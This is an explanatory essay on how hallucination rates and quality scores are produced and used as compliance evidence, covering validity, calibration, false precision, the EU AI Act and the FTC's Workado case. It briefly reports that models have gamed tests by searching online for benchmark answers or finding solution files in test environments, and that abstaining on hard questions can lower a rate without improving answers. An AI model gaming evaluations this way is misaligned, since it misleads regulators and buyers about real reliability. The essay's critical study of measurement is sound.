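# Hallucination and quality scores as compliance evidence: validity, calibration, gaming and false precision

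## What hallucination and quality scores are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes present claims as fact that are false or that their source does not support. This is usually called hallucination. Companies that build or use these systems test how often it happens and report the result as a hallucination rate. They also report quality scores, which rate a broad property such as helpfulness or clarity on a fixed scale, commonly 0 to 1 or 1 to 5. Regulators, courts and buyers receive both as compliance evidence, meaning material intended to show that a system meets a legal or regulatory requirement.

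In an invented example, a firm that sells a customer-service assistant to banks tells a regulator only that the assistant's hallucination rate is 1.5%. The regulator can't tell whether that is a share of answers or of the separate statements inside answers, or whether an error means a conflict with the bank's own documents or with the facts. The rate could come from 3 errors in 200 answers or 150 in 10,000. The regulator also doesn't know who wrote the test questions, whether they resemble what customers ask, who or what judged the answers, how often that judge makes mistakes, or whether the firm counted any questions the assistant declined. Someone settled all these points, knowingly or not, in producing the percentage. The assistant may also have changed since the test.

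### How testers arrive at a rate

A tester first chooses inputs. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software and publishes a widely quoted ranking of models, asks every model to summarise each article in a private collection of more than 7,700, from news stories to technical manuals. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the paper on which much of the current method is based, asked models for short biographies of people who have a Wikipedia page.

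The tester then runs the system, and the instructions given to it can affect the score. Vectara's prompt tells the model to use only the passage, to infer nothing and to keep its response to at most a fifth of the passage's length. A bank customer would not type these instructions. The same question can also produce different answers on different runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, therefore advises running each question several times and recording the exact model version and settings.

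The next step is to split each answer into units small enough to check. Rasa, which makes software for building assistants, documents a test with this reference text: a bank replaces a debit card free of charge once per calendar year, further replacements cost $12 each, and standard delivery takes five to seven business days. Suppose the assistant answers that the first replacement is free, that another costs $12, and that it will arrive in three days. This answer contains three statements. In the last, "it" has to become "a replacement card" so that the statement can be checked on its own. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this among the conditions for a good split, along with each piece being checkable and following from the original sentence without additions. Some tests skip this step. Vectara's software, for example, grades each summary as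 a whole.

An automated judge, a model or program that grades another system's output in place of a person, then labels each unit. Here it should mark the free card and the $12 as supported and the three days as unsupported. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the judge labels each unit supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts in the system's favour. Under that rule, if the assistant had added that customers can collect the card at a branch, which the reference text does not mention, the remark could lower the score even if it were true. Vectara's detector gives each summary a number from 0 to 1, and Vectara calls anything under 0.5 a hallucination, so summaries at 0.51 and 0.99 both count as free of hallucination when the rate is calculated.

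The rest is arithmetic. For an answer y, Min and colleagues compute

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

where an atomic fact is a short sentence carrying one piece of information. They average f over all the answers in which the model did not decline to respond. The debit-card answer gets 2/3. Subtract that from one and the result is a hallucination rate per statement, here 1/3. A tester who counts whole answers would record one hallucinated answer out of one.

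The share of statements that are false and the share of answers containing at least one false statement can differ widely on the same test. If 1,000 answers of 20 statements each contain 300 false statements in total, the rate per statement is 1.5%. The rate per answer depends on how the false statements are distributed. It is 30% if each one is in a different answer, but 1.5% if they are all in 15 answers where every statement is false.

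The formula also assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact carries the same weight, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues state these assumptions and chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there. They are harder to meet at a bank. A wrong delivery time would count as much as a wrong interest rate, and a folder with both last year's and this year's fee schedules would violate the assumption that the information doesn't conflict.

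### A score out of five

Quality scores are simpler to produce. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a typical instruction, in which the judge receives a question, an answer and a list of criteria, and must rate overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), returning one whole number and no explanation. In Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, the documentation of a commercial testing kit, the judge also gives a written reason. The kit then compares the rating with a threshold, 3 by default, and prints "pass" or "fail". A developer can average these ratings over all the test questions to get a score such as 4.6.

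That average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but nothing in the instruction ensures that "very poor" and "poor" are exactly as far apart as "good" and "excellent". *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses scales of this kind to look for evasion and censorship, therefore treats its scores as ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distances. A mean also hides the spread. Six fives and four fours average 4.6, as do nine fives and a one. A regulator would want to be able to distinguish these cases if the answer that scored one misinformed a customer about an overdraft.

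### The basic vocabulary

An output is *faithful* if the document the system received supports it, and *factual* if it is true, whatever the document contains. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This reply is factual but unfaithful, and they expect that a researcher on summarisation would call it a hallucination and a researcher on question answering would not. An output can also be faithful but false. Microsoft gives an example in which the background text says Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the system correctly answers "Warsaw". If the text said Paris instead, the answer "Paris" would be faithful but false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination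 Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring) measures.

Under either definition, the score stands in for something the regulator cares about but cannot observe directly, such as whether the assistant is reliable enough to tell customers about fees. Measurement specialists call this the *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where nobody can check a personality score against the personality itself.

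*Reliability*, as a technical term, is how far repeated measurements, or different judges, agree. A judge that gives every long answer a 5 is highly reliable but worthless as a measure of accuracy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges, distinguishes random from systematic measurement error. Adding questions reduces random error, which scatters scores, but not systematic error, which pushes them in one direction. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American standards for educational and psychological tests, also treats disagreement among competent graders as a source of error.

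A reliable score may still lack validity, but its reliability limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that this limit exists because measurement error weakens the correlation between any two measures. In the classical formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A judge with a reliability of 0.64 could therefore show a correlation of at most 0.8, even with an error-free measure.

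*Calibration* has two senses, and a compliance file may contain both. In measurement science, it means checking an instrument against a trusted reference. JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of metrology, describes two steps: establishing how the instrument's readings relate to reference values of known uncertainty, then using that relation to turn later readings into results. For an automated judge, the reference would be careful human grading of a sample of the same answers. Schools use the word similarly for human graders; in Maryland Public Schools' *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*, it means checking that each scorer applies the scoring standards correctly.

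A system has good probability calibration when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the statements it gives 80% confidence are correct. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer has perfect probability calibration, but four in ten of its answers are wrong. A supplier who calls its system "well calibrated" may mean only this, whether or not anyone has checked the judge.

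*Abstention* is declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. Users should often want it, but it makes a hallucination rate harder to interpret. Vectara computes its rate only on the articles that a model did summarise, and publishes an answer rate alongside because a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult ones. If an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong, its rate is 3%. If it then declines the 200 hardest, which account for 20 of the errors, the rate falls to 10 in 800, or 1.25%, though no answer has improved. Customers receive 20 fewer wrong answers but also 180 fewer right ones, and whether that is progress depends on the construct being measured.

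*Gaming* means raising a score without improving the property it stands for. The supplier's change was gaming if the supplier made it to raise the score and the assistant became no more useful or trustworthy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of cruder methods, such as models searching for benchmark answers online or finding solution files left in the testing environment.

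A *pass mark* is a score above which someone treats a system as compliant. Microsoft's default of 3 and the threshold of 0.8 in Rasa's debit-card test serve the same purpose for a single answer. In Rasa's test, an answer with ten statements, one of them false, scores 0.9 and passes, even if nobody conceals the false statement.

### Two faults that make up false precision

*False precision* means stating a number more exactly than the evidence behind it allows, and two quite different faults go under that name.

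One form of false precision is reporting more digits than the sampling error supports. Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from testing these questions and not others. Cole (2015), in *Too many digits*, cites a rule of thumb of two or three significant digits. Clymo (2019), in *How many of the digits in a mean of 12.3456789012 are worth reporting?*, says the last digit worth reporting is in the same decimal place as the first, or at most the second, digit of the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. For percentages, Clymo would round to the nearest whole per cent with 51 to 100 cases and to the nearest tenth with 101 to 10,000, so one error in 80 answers should be reported as 1%, not 1.25%. This mistake is easy to make with software. For example, Microsoft's kit prints "5.0" for a rating that can only be a whole number.

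Rounding is still only weak protection against false precision. If the bank supplier's 1.5% rests on 3 errors in 200 answers, the standard error is √(0.015 × 0.985 / 200), or about 0.9 percentage points, and Clymo's rule allows the figure to be reported as 1.5%. But a difference of one error would have changed the score to 1% or 2%. The regulator therefore needs the number of cases as well as a sensibly rounded score.

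The other fault is giving an exact answer to a different question from the one asked, which rounding cannot fix. Hand (2023), re-reading a 1962 paper by the statistician John Tukey, quotes Tukey's preference for an approximate answer to the right question over "an exact answer to the wrong question, which can always be made precise". The regulator wants to know how often the assistant misleads bank customers, but the supplier has measured how often one judge, on one set of questions, failed to find support for a statement in one set of documents. With 100,000 answers, the standard error would drop to about 0.04 percentage points and "1.53%" would be acceptable under Clymo's rule, but the regulator's question would be no closer to an answer. Clymo, whose rules deal only with precision, adds that bias may often have the bigger effect.

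Future Ethics, summarising a 2026 report by the US standards institute NIST, applies a similar distinction to procurement, where a buyer needs to know whether a score on a benchmark's own questions carries over to other questions. A loose definition also adds uncertainty to a score. Metrologists call the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in a definition "definitional uncertainty", and JCGM describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of the thing defined. Until supplier and regulator agree whether a true but unsupported statement is a hallucination, further testing cannot reduce the uncertainty below that minimum.

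Error can enter before any test begins, when a company offers a score as proof that it has met a legal duty that was not written in terms of scores. The test may measure a different property from the one the rule covers. Its designers choose a definition of hallucination and a denominator, and other choices would have given a different rate. The judge mislabels some answers, and the sample may be too small to support a rate as low as the one reported. Averaging and a pass mark then reduce many results to one verdict, which can hide serious failures among trivial ones. Once money or permission depends on the verdict, as it has in other regulated fields, people and models find ways to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. Officials also cannot correct for anything the supplier leaves out of the documentation.

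## How scores become evidence of compliance

A hallucination rate can reach an authority in several ways. A law may require the supplier to declare it. A rule may set a maximum rate and bar any system that exceeds it from the market. The supplier may advertise the rate, in which case consumer law requires evidence for it. Or the supplier may keep measuring the rate after release and treat a rise as a warning that something has changed.

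The figure has to meet a different standard for each use. Buyers can compare declared rates only if the suppliers measured them in the same way. If the pass mark is 2%, an official has to know that the true rate is below 2%. The bank supplier's sample of 200 answers, 3 of them wrong, is too small to establish that. An advertised rate has to hold for the uses the advertisement describes. For monitoring, a judge that misses half the errors may be good enough if it misses half of them every month, because the aim is to notice a change.

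### The figure that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its accuracy rules to "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, promotion and credit scoring. The rules would apply to a language model that a bank used to assess whether loan applicants are creditworthy, but probably not to an assistant that only explains card fees.

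Under paragraph 1 of the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must work with bodies such as metrology authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under paragraph 3, providers, the companies that put systems on the market, must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also cover the accuracy a user can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that might affect it.

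The instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Providers must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities, and Annex IV lists its contents. Point 3 of the annex requires the system's overall expected accuracy for its intended purpose and its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the deployer will use it. Other points require the main characteristics of the test data, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system therefore receives an accuracy figure, but much of the evidence for it is in documentation written for the authorities.

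None of these provisions specifies a metric, sets a minimum level or requires a statement of uncertainty beside the declared figure. Suppose a provider sells software that summarises loan applications for a credit officer. The same test might allow it to declare either that 98.5% of statements are supported or that 70% of summaries contain no unsupported statements. Each is a metric with a level, as paragraph 3 requires. Article 15 sets no threshold that either would fail, and it does not require the provider to disclose whether it tested 1,000 summaries or 50.

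Some of this openness is justified, because the same article covers software that reads X-rays, ranks job applicants and scores borrowers, and no single metric would suit them all. But it also leaves the choice of metric to the provider, with "appropriate" as the only threshold. According to the preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, what is appropriate depends on the intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a level that is acceptable one year may be too low a few years later.

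The recital also refers to legal metrology, the body of law that makes shop scales and utility meters trustworthy. It cites two EU directives, one on weighing instruments and one on measuring instruments, and describes their purpose as accurate measurement and fair, transparent commercial transactions. Those directives go much further than the AI Act. They fix a maximum permissible error for, say, a water meter, and a manufacturer can't sell a meter that exceeds it. Such a limit is workable because everyone agrees what a litre is and laboratories can supply a trusted reference for it, whereas hallucination has no agreed definition or trusted reference. The recital urges providers to communicate their figures clearly and without "misleading statements", but a recital only guides the interpretation of a law and creates no duty.

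### The missing accuracy standard

The EU normally settles such technical questions through harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission's guidance lists accuracy specifications among the standards requested. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025.

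For some time the accuracy standard was to be prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). In February 2026 it looked close to public enquiry, when national members comment and vote. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported that the working group had reviewed the last objections on 28 and 30 January and was about to send its final version to the Commission.

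The plan had changed by July 2026, when Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, gave the title of prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency" and listed no part on accuracy. Accuracy is now a separate project, Part 4, with a start date of 4 August 2026 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's catalogue. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* briefly describes the scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the accuracy of AI systems in any sector. DIN still lists the draft of Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency, so a reader can easily pick up the wrong document.

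The EU postponed the duties partly because standards were lacking. The postponement is in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the Council approved on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, Article 15 does not oblige any provider to declare an accuracy figure.

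The accuracy standard therefore has a little under sixteen months between the start of its own project and the first of these dates. The quality management standard, the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems published by October 2026, shows that this is possible but tight. ETUC reported that the draft of that standard failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The standard was published about nine months later. The drafters of Part 4 can presumably reuse some of the text they wrote for the old Part 2.

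Another draft, ISO/IEC 23282, may matter more for systems that produce text. It is an international standard, which the European committee is also working on, for evaluating software that processes human language. ETUC describes it as a guide to selecting, carrying out and interpreting such evaluations, with requirements on how testers implement each metric. It could in principle settle some of the choices behind a hallucination rate, such as the unit of counting. In July 2026 Portail Qualité still listed it as under development.

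Outsiders have little chance to check whether either document will define hallucination or require a margin of error, because the standards bodies treat work in progress as confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent, although the standards bodies write the texts.

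### What Spain's supervisor asks providers to document

In the meantime, providers can use a guide to the accuracy requirements from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). It came out of a pilot scheme in which companies worked through the Act with officials and advisers. The guide is not binding, and AESIA intends to revise it to reflect the Digital Omnibus. It names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for evaluating accuracy, but that reference is already out of date.

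AESIA lets the provider choose the metric but wants the reasons recorded. The metric should follow from the system's intended purpose and help reduce the risks the provider has identified. One worked example is a system that sorts complaints into true and false. The main risk is that it labels a true complaint false and the complainant receives the wrong treatment. The provider in the example chooses the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen false complaint as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The provider also reports a confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong classifications for each category. This table is needed because the area under the curve does not show how many true complaints the system rejects at the cut-off in use.

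AESIA's guide covers two kinds of uncertainty. The first, discussed in the passage on uncertainty and accuracy, is the system's confidence in a single output, such as a percentage displayed beside the result. Providers must document this confidence, and AESIA notes that the outputs of an uncalibrated model may lack a meaningful confidence value. This is a matter of probability calibration, and it doesn't show whether a hallucination rate of 1.5% could really be 4%. To judge that, a regulator needs the second kind, the uncertainty of the rate itself, which AESIA covers in its template for a model card (a summary sheet about a model). In the card, the provider should explain how it calculated the standard deviation or confidence interval of each metric, and whether a figure is, for example, the average of five runs.

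AESIA presents the model card as an option for providers who want to go beyond the legal minimum. Yet in its commentary on point 3 of Annex IV, it lists "error margins" among the things a provider must document, although the passage it quotes from the annex doesn't mention them. A provider who follows only the wording of the Act might therefore leave out the margin of error that AESIA's commentary calls for. Even if the provider includes it, the margin would go into the technical documentation, where the deployer may never see it.

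AESIA lists about a dozen tests and procedures for statistical significance and advises providers to choose according to how their data are distributed and whether the results depend on one another. McNemar's test, for example, suits two versions of an assistant that answer the same questions. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the old version makes 30 errors, and the new one corrects 12 of these but adds 4 others. The error rate falls from 3.0% to 2.2%. The test uses only the 16 questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If neither version were better, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result does not show an improvement.

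Tests like this help to show whether one version is better than another, but not whether either is accurate enough, since a new version can be significantly better than a very bad old one. AESIA's example is also a comparison. The provider of a system that ranks employees for promotion uses a significance test to compare candidate models and to track one model as it changes.

The guide is of little help with generated text. Its glossary defines accuracy, for classification models, as the share of predictions that are correct. That definition suits a system that sorts complaints, but a summary is not a single prediction. For language models, the annex of metrics lists perplexity, word error rate, BLEU and METEOR, among others. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Word error rate compares a transcript of speech with a correct one. BLEU and METEOR compare a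 machine translation with a reference translation, BLEU by counting the word sequences they share. None of these metrics was designed to detect false statements. If the reference text reads "further replacements cost $12 each" and the output reads "further replacements cost $15 each", four of the five words match even though the price given to the customer is wrong.

The list includes no measure of hallucination or faithfulness. For tasks such as summarising, AESIA refers providers to a table in the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, and GPT-3 is also the latest of its example baseline language models. AESIA stresses that the list is not exhaustive, so a provider could still choose a hallucination rate and justify it. The guide would help the provider justify that choice and keep records, but not make the many decisions that go into the rate.

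### Watching the figure after release

AESIA also describes how a score can work as a monitoring signal. Point 9 of Annex IV requires providers to describe how they will evaluate the system's performance once it is on the market, including a monitoring plan. AESIA interprets this as a procedure for tracking accuracy over time, recording any decline and correcting it. It recommends that providers store every accuracy figure they have communicated and give deployers a screen for following the metrics. In the promotion example, a panel displays accuracy over time so that staff can act when it leaves a set range.

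This is easier for some systems than for others. A company that predicts late payments eventually learns who paid late, but nobody automatically learns whether an assistant's answer was right. The supplier has to have people check a sample or let an automated judge grade live answers. An automated judge is cheap enough to run every day, and a jump in the error rate from 1.5% to 3% deserves investigation even if both figures are somewhat wrong. However, the figures are comparable only if the judge, its instructions and the mix of questions stay the same. If the supplier switches to a stricter judge, the rate may rise even though the assistant hasn't changed.

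### Ratings and pass marks

Singapore does have official guidance that names hallucination. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), published by IMDA, the government agency responsible for digital development, is a set of voluntary guidelines. It is meant to help companies judge whether the applications they build on large language models meet a baseline of safety and reliability. IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies had real applications tested, and on comments from more than 60 companies in a public consultation. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, in its summary of the kit, lists "hallucination and inaccuracy" first among five common risks, which also include biased decisions and data leakage.

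AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* gives instructions for using the kit's accompanying software, which turns test results into grades. Its example, a test for data disclosure, illustrates the general procedure. The user selects the test, connects an automated judge (here OpenAI's GPT-4o), chooses how many prompts to run and receives an overall rating from A to E based on the final score.

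Such a rating has no legal force, but a cautious buyer could accept only systems with an A, which would make the boundary between A and B that buyer's pass mark. The user chooses the number of prompts, and an A from 20 prompts looks the same as an A from 2,000. The software also produces a report and a detailed results file, so a buyer can learn more by asking for these. Some governments set pass marks directly, as China does in its standard GB/T 45654.

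### Workado and the 98 percent claim

Advertising law sets no official metric or threshold. The company chooses the number, and the regulator can demand evidence for it. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought such a case against Workado, which sold a tool for telling AI-generated text from human writing. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed over 98 percent accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC's complaint cited independent testing in which the tool was right 53 percent of the time on general-purpose content, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing if half the texts were human.

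The FTC attributed the gap to the underlying model, which it said had been trained to classify only academic writing. Workado had promoted the tool as suitable for ordinary users and said its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The complaint alleged a violation of section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

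The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as claimed. The FTC approved the order after answering two public comments, and FKKS, a law firm's advertising blog, dates it to 28 August 2025. The FTC page that recorded the approval still listed the case as "Pending" in January 2026, although the order was already final.

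Workado sold a detector, but a chatbot supplier could easily make the same mistake. A hallucination rate measured on short news articles may be correct for news articles but quite wrong for insurance contracts. If the supplier advertises the rate without saying what kind of document was tested, customers may assume it holds for their own documents. Texas has already used consumer law in a dispute about hallucination rates, which it settled with the medical software company Pieces Technologies.

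It is less clear how much evidence would have been enough. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), by Crowell, a law firm that advises companies, says that the standards for evidence of AI performance are still developing and will probably require information about a model's training and testing. An advertiser knows that it needs support for "98 percent", but not how many texts it must test or what kinds. If a company publishes no claim, the authority has nothing to check under advertising law. The AI Act's duty to declare a figure would close that gap for high-risk systems.

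### The case for numbers

By advertising 98%, Workado gave independent testers a specific claim to contradict. The FTC would have had a much weaker case if the company had promised only "highly reliable detection", because no test could disprove "highly" and American courts generally treat vague praise as puffery that no sensible buyer relies on. A specific figure would also expose a provider to challenge under the AI Act. If the instructions for use declare a 1.5% error rate and a bank that repeats the test finds 6%, the bank has a specific complaint to take to the provider or to an authority.

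Numbers also allow comparisons that written assurances don't. A provider can honestly write that its system "performs well for all applicants" even if the system makes twice as many errors for one group as for another. That difference is harder to hide if the provider has to state the accuracy for each group, as Annex IV requires. Buyers can also use error rates to rank suppliers. And having to publish a figure at least forces a provider to run a test, which some might otherwise skip.

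These are strong arguments for requiring numbers, but they assume that someone else can repeat the measurement. This was simple in Workado's case, because a tester could collect texts of known origin, run the detector and count the right answers, with little room for dispute about which answers were right. But when the bank objects that it found 6%, the supplier of a text-generating system can reply that the bank used a different unit of counting, a different definition of error or a stricter judge. If the supplier never recorded its own choices on these points, an authority can't tell which party is right, and the figure is hardly easier to enforce than general praise.

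A vague number may even be worse than a vague sentence. An official who reads "we consider the system accurate" will probably ask how the company knows, but may accept "98.5% accurate" without asking, because the number seems to answer that question. AESIA concedes that model cards have a similar weakness, since until there is a standard format, their value depends on the integrity of whoever fills them in.

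A supplier and a bank may agree on every detail of the test, and both arrive at 1.5%, but still disagree about what they have measured. The supplier may think Article 15 is about whether summaries match the loan applications, while the bank may think it is about whether credit officers who rely on the summaries reach the right decisions.

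## Whether a score measures what the rule is about

A hallucination rate is calculated from labels, while the AI Act's accuracy rule exists to protect people from the consequences of inaccurate systems. Anyone who offers the rate as evidence of compliance relies on a chain of inferences. With the software that summarises loan applications, the provider first infers from a judge's labels that about 1.5% of the statements in the test summaries are actually unsupported. It then infers that the same will hold for the applications the bank receives next month, and from this that credit officers who rely on the summaries will seldom misjudge an applicant.

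Each step can fail while the others hold. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 decides whether an answer means the same as an expected answer. Nobody separately checks whether the answer is true, so the label records faithfulness to a reference rather than factuality. The test applications may be neatly typed while the bank's own are scanned and half legible. A summary can also score perfectly because every statement in it is supported, yet leave out an applicant's second income, so that the officer turns down a loan the bank should have made.

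### Three accounts of validity

Construct validity concerns this whole chain, and psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what would make the chain sound. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the three most influential accounts and asks which suits language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour. A test is valid to the extent that its scores correlate as the network predicts. A simple network for hallucination might predict that a model that does badly on one hallucination test does badly on others, that it makes more errors on obscure topics than on familiar ones, and that its score is unrelated to how politely it writes. If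 polite models scored better, either the test or the network would be wrong, and one could not tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because the designers of AI benchmarks have only begun to validate them properly.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane moved the question of validity from the construct to the use of the score. They ask whether evidence supports a particular interpretation for a particular purpose, so a score can be valid for choosing between two models but invalid for licensing either. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a score as part of validity. Critics, including Denny Borsboom, reply that this makes validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Freiesleben adds that the approach gives little help in working out what a complex construct such as reasoning is.

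Borsboom's own account, from 2004, is much stricter. The property must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores, as heat causes the column in a thermometer to rise. Freiesleben finds this hard to defend for language models, since research on their internal workings has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. A further problem is that hallucination may have several causes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports a survey of 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, who could select any number of dimensions as important for classifying it. Nineteen selected the distinction between lacking the relevant knowledge and misapplying it, and 18 selected the distinction between errors that come from the training data and errors that arise while the model produces its answer. If they are right, a rate that counts all false statements alike combines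 the effects of different causes, and on Borsboom's account it would not measure any single property.

Freiesleben sides with Cronbach and Meehl. Their network requires researchers to say what they mean by a capability without having to assume it exists inside the model. It is also easier to fill in for models than for people, because researchers can give a model any number of tests. Borsboom objects that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that any real causal structure would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition.

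For compliance evidence, Messick and Kane's approach looks more useful. A regulator has a particular use for a score, such as deciding whether a bank may deploy a system, and needs to know whether the score supports that use. Freiesleben's argument is about broad capabilities and allows for this approach. He notes that validation frameworks for narrower constructs, such as weather forecasting, already use the inferential view, and that the network account would benefit from it when people consider the legal implications of scores. In practice, the accounts rely on much the same evidence: whether the test covers the task, whether its results agree with related measures and differ from unrelated ones, and whether they predict anything outside the test.

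### How often designers check

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach helped bring this way of thinking into computing with their 2021 work on fairness, but most designers of AI tests have yet to adopt it. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, selected from an initial 46,114 articles. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, using whatever questions were easily available. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

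Of the papers, 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. About 35% compared it with other benchmarks that measure similar things, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. These percentages are inexact, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes tests that companies publish without peer review, which are often the ones in a compliance file.

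### Coverage of the real task

The mix of questions in a test can change a hallucination rate a great deal. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), which used real conversations between people and chatbots, hallucinations appeared in 31.4% of question-and-answer pairs, but in 60% of those about maths and numbers. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, saw a similar pattern in questions their software generated from Wikipedia. Models got numeric and statistical answers wrong 31.7% of the time on average, but years, decades and historical periods less than 9% of the time. Bank customers ask about fees, rates and limits, so a test of general trivia could easily understate how often they get a wrong answer.

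Simulated customers may also be too easy a test. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found significantly more hallucinations in conversations with real people than with simulated users, and attributes this to real people asking for details, such as a specific weather forecast or a web address. The comparison is imperfect because participants flagged errors in their own conversations, while outside annotators checked the simulated ones.

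Some test designers insert errors into correct answers to get enough examples of every type. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test for hallucination detectors in Korean finance, does this with five types of error. To see which errors occur without insertion, its designers also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 404 of the questions. An automated judge classed 282 of the 808 responses as hallucinations, and all five types occurred. But only 35 responses contradicted the source, could not be verified from it or were irrelevant. The inserted errors are therefore of types that models also produce on their own, but their proportions don't show how often a customer would meet each type.

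### Agreement between hallucination tests

If several tests measure hallucination, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Deniz and colleagues compared model rankings on their newly generated questions with those on an existing leaderboard that combines public tests. Both rankings had the same top four models in the same order. Across the 14 models in their main results, about 80 of the 91 possible pairs were in the same order on both.

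Agreement with the individual public tests varied more. Deniz and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.695 for SimpleQA and 0.653 for TriviaQA, which both ask short factual questions, but only 0.289 for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.289 means that the two tests ranked about 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A supplier could therefore look better or worse than a rival depending on which well-known test it reported.

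A regulator that sets a pass mark has a further problem, because it relies on the score itself, and correlations only show whether two tests rank models in a similar order. Grok 4 scored 66.0 out of 100 on the leaderboard and 90.7 on the new questions, so with a pass mark of 80 it would fail the first test and pass the second. GPT-5 came first on both, with 83.9 and 92.9, but its apparent error rate on the new questions was less than half its rate on the leaderboard.

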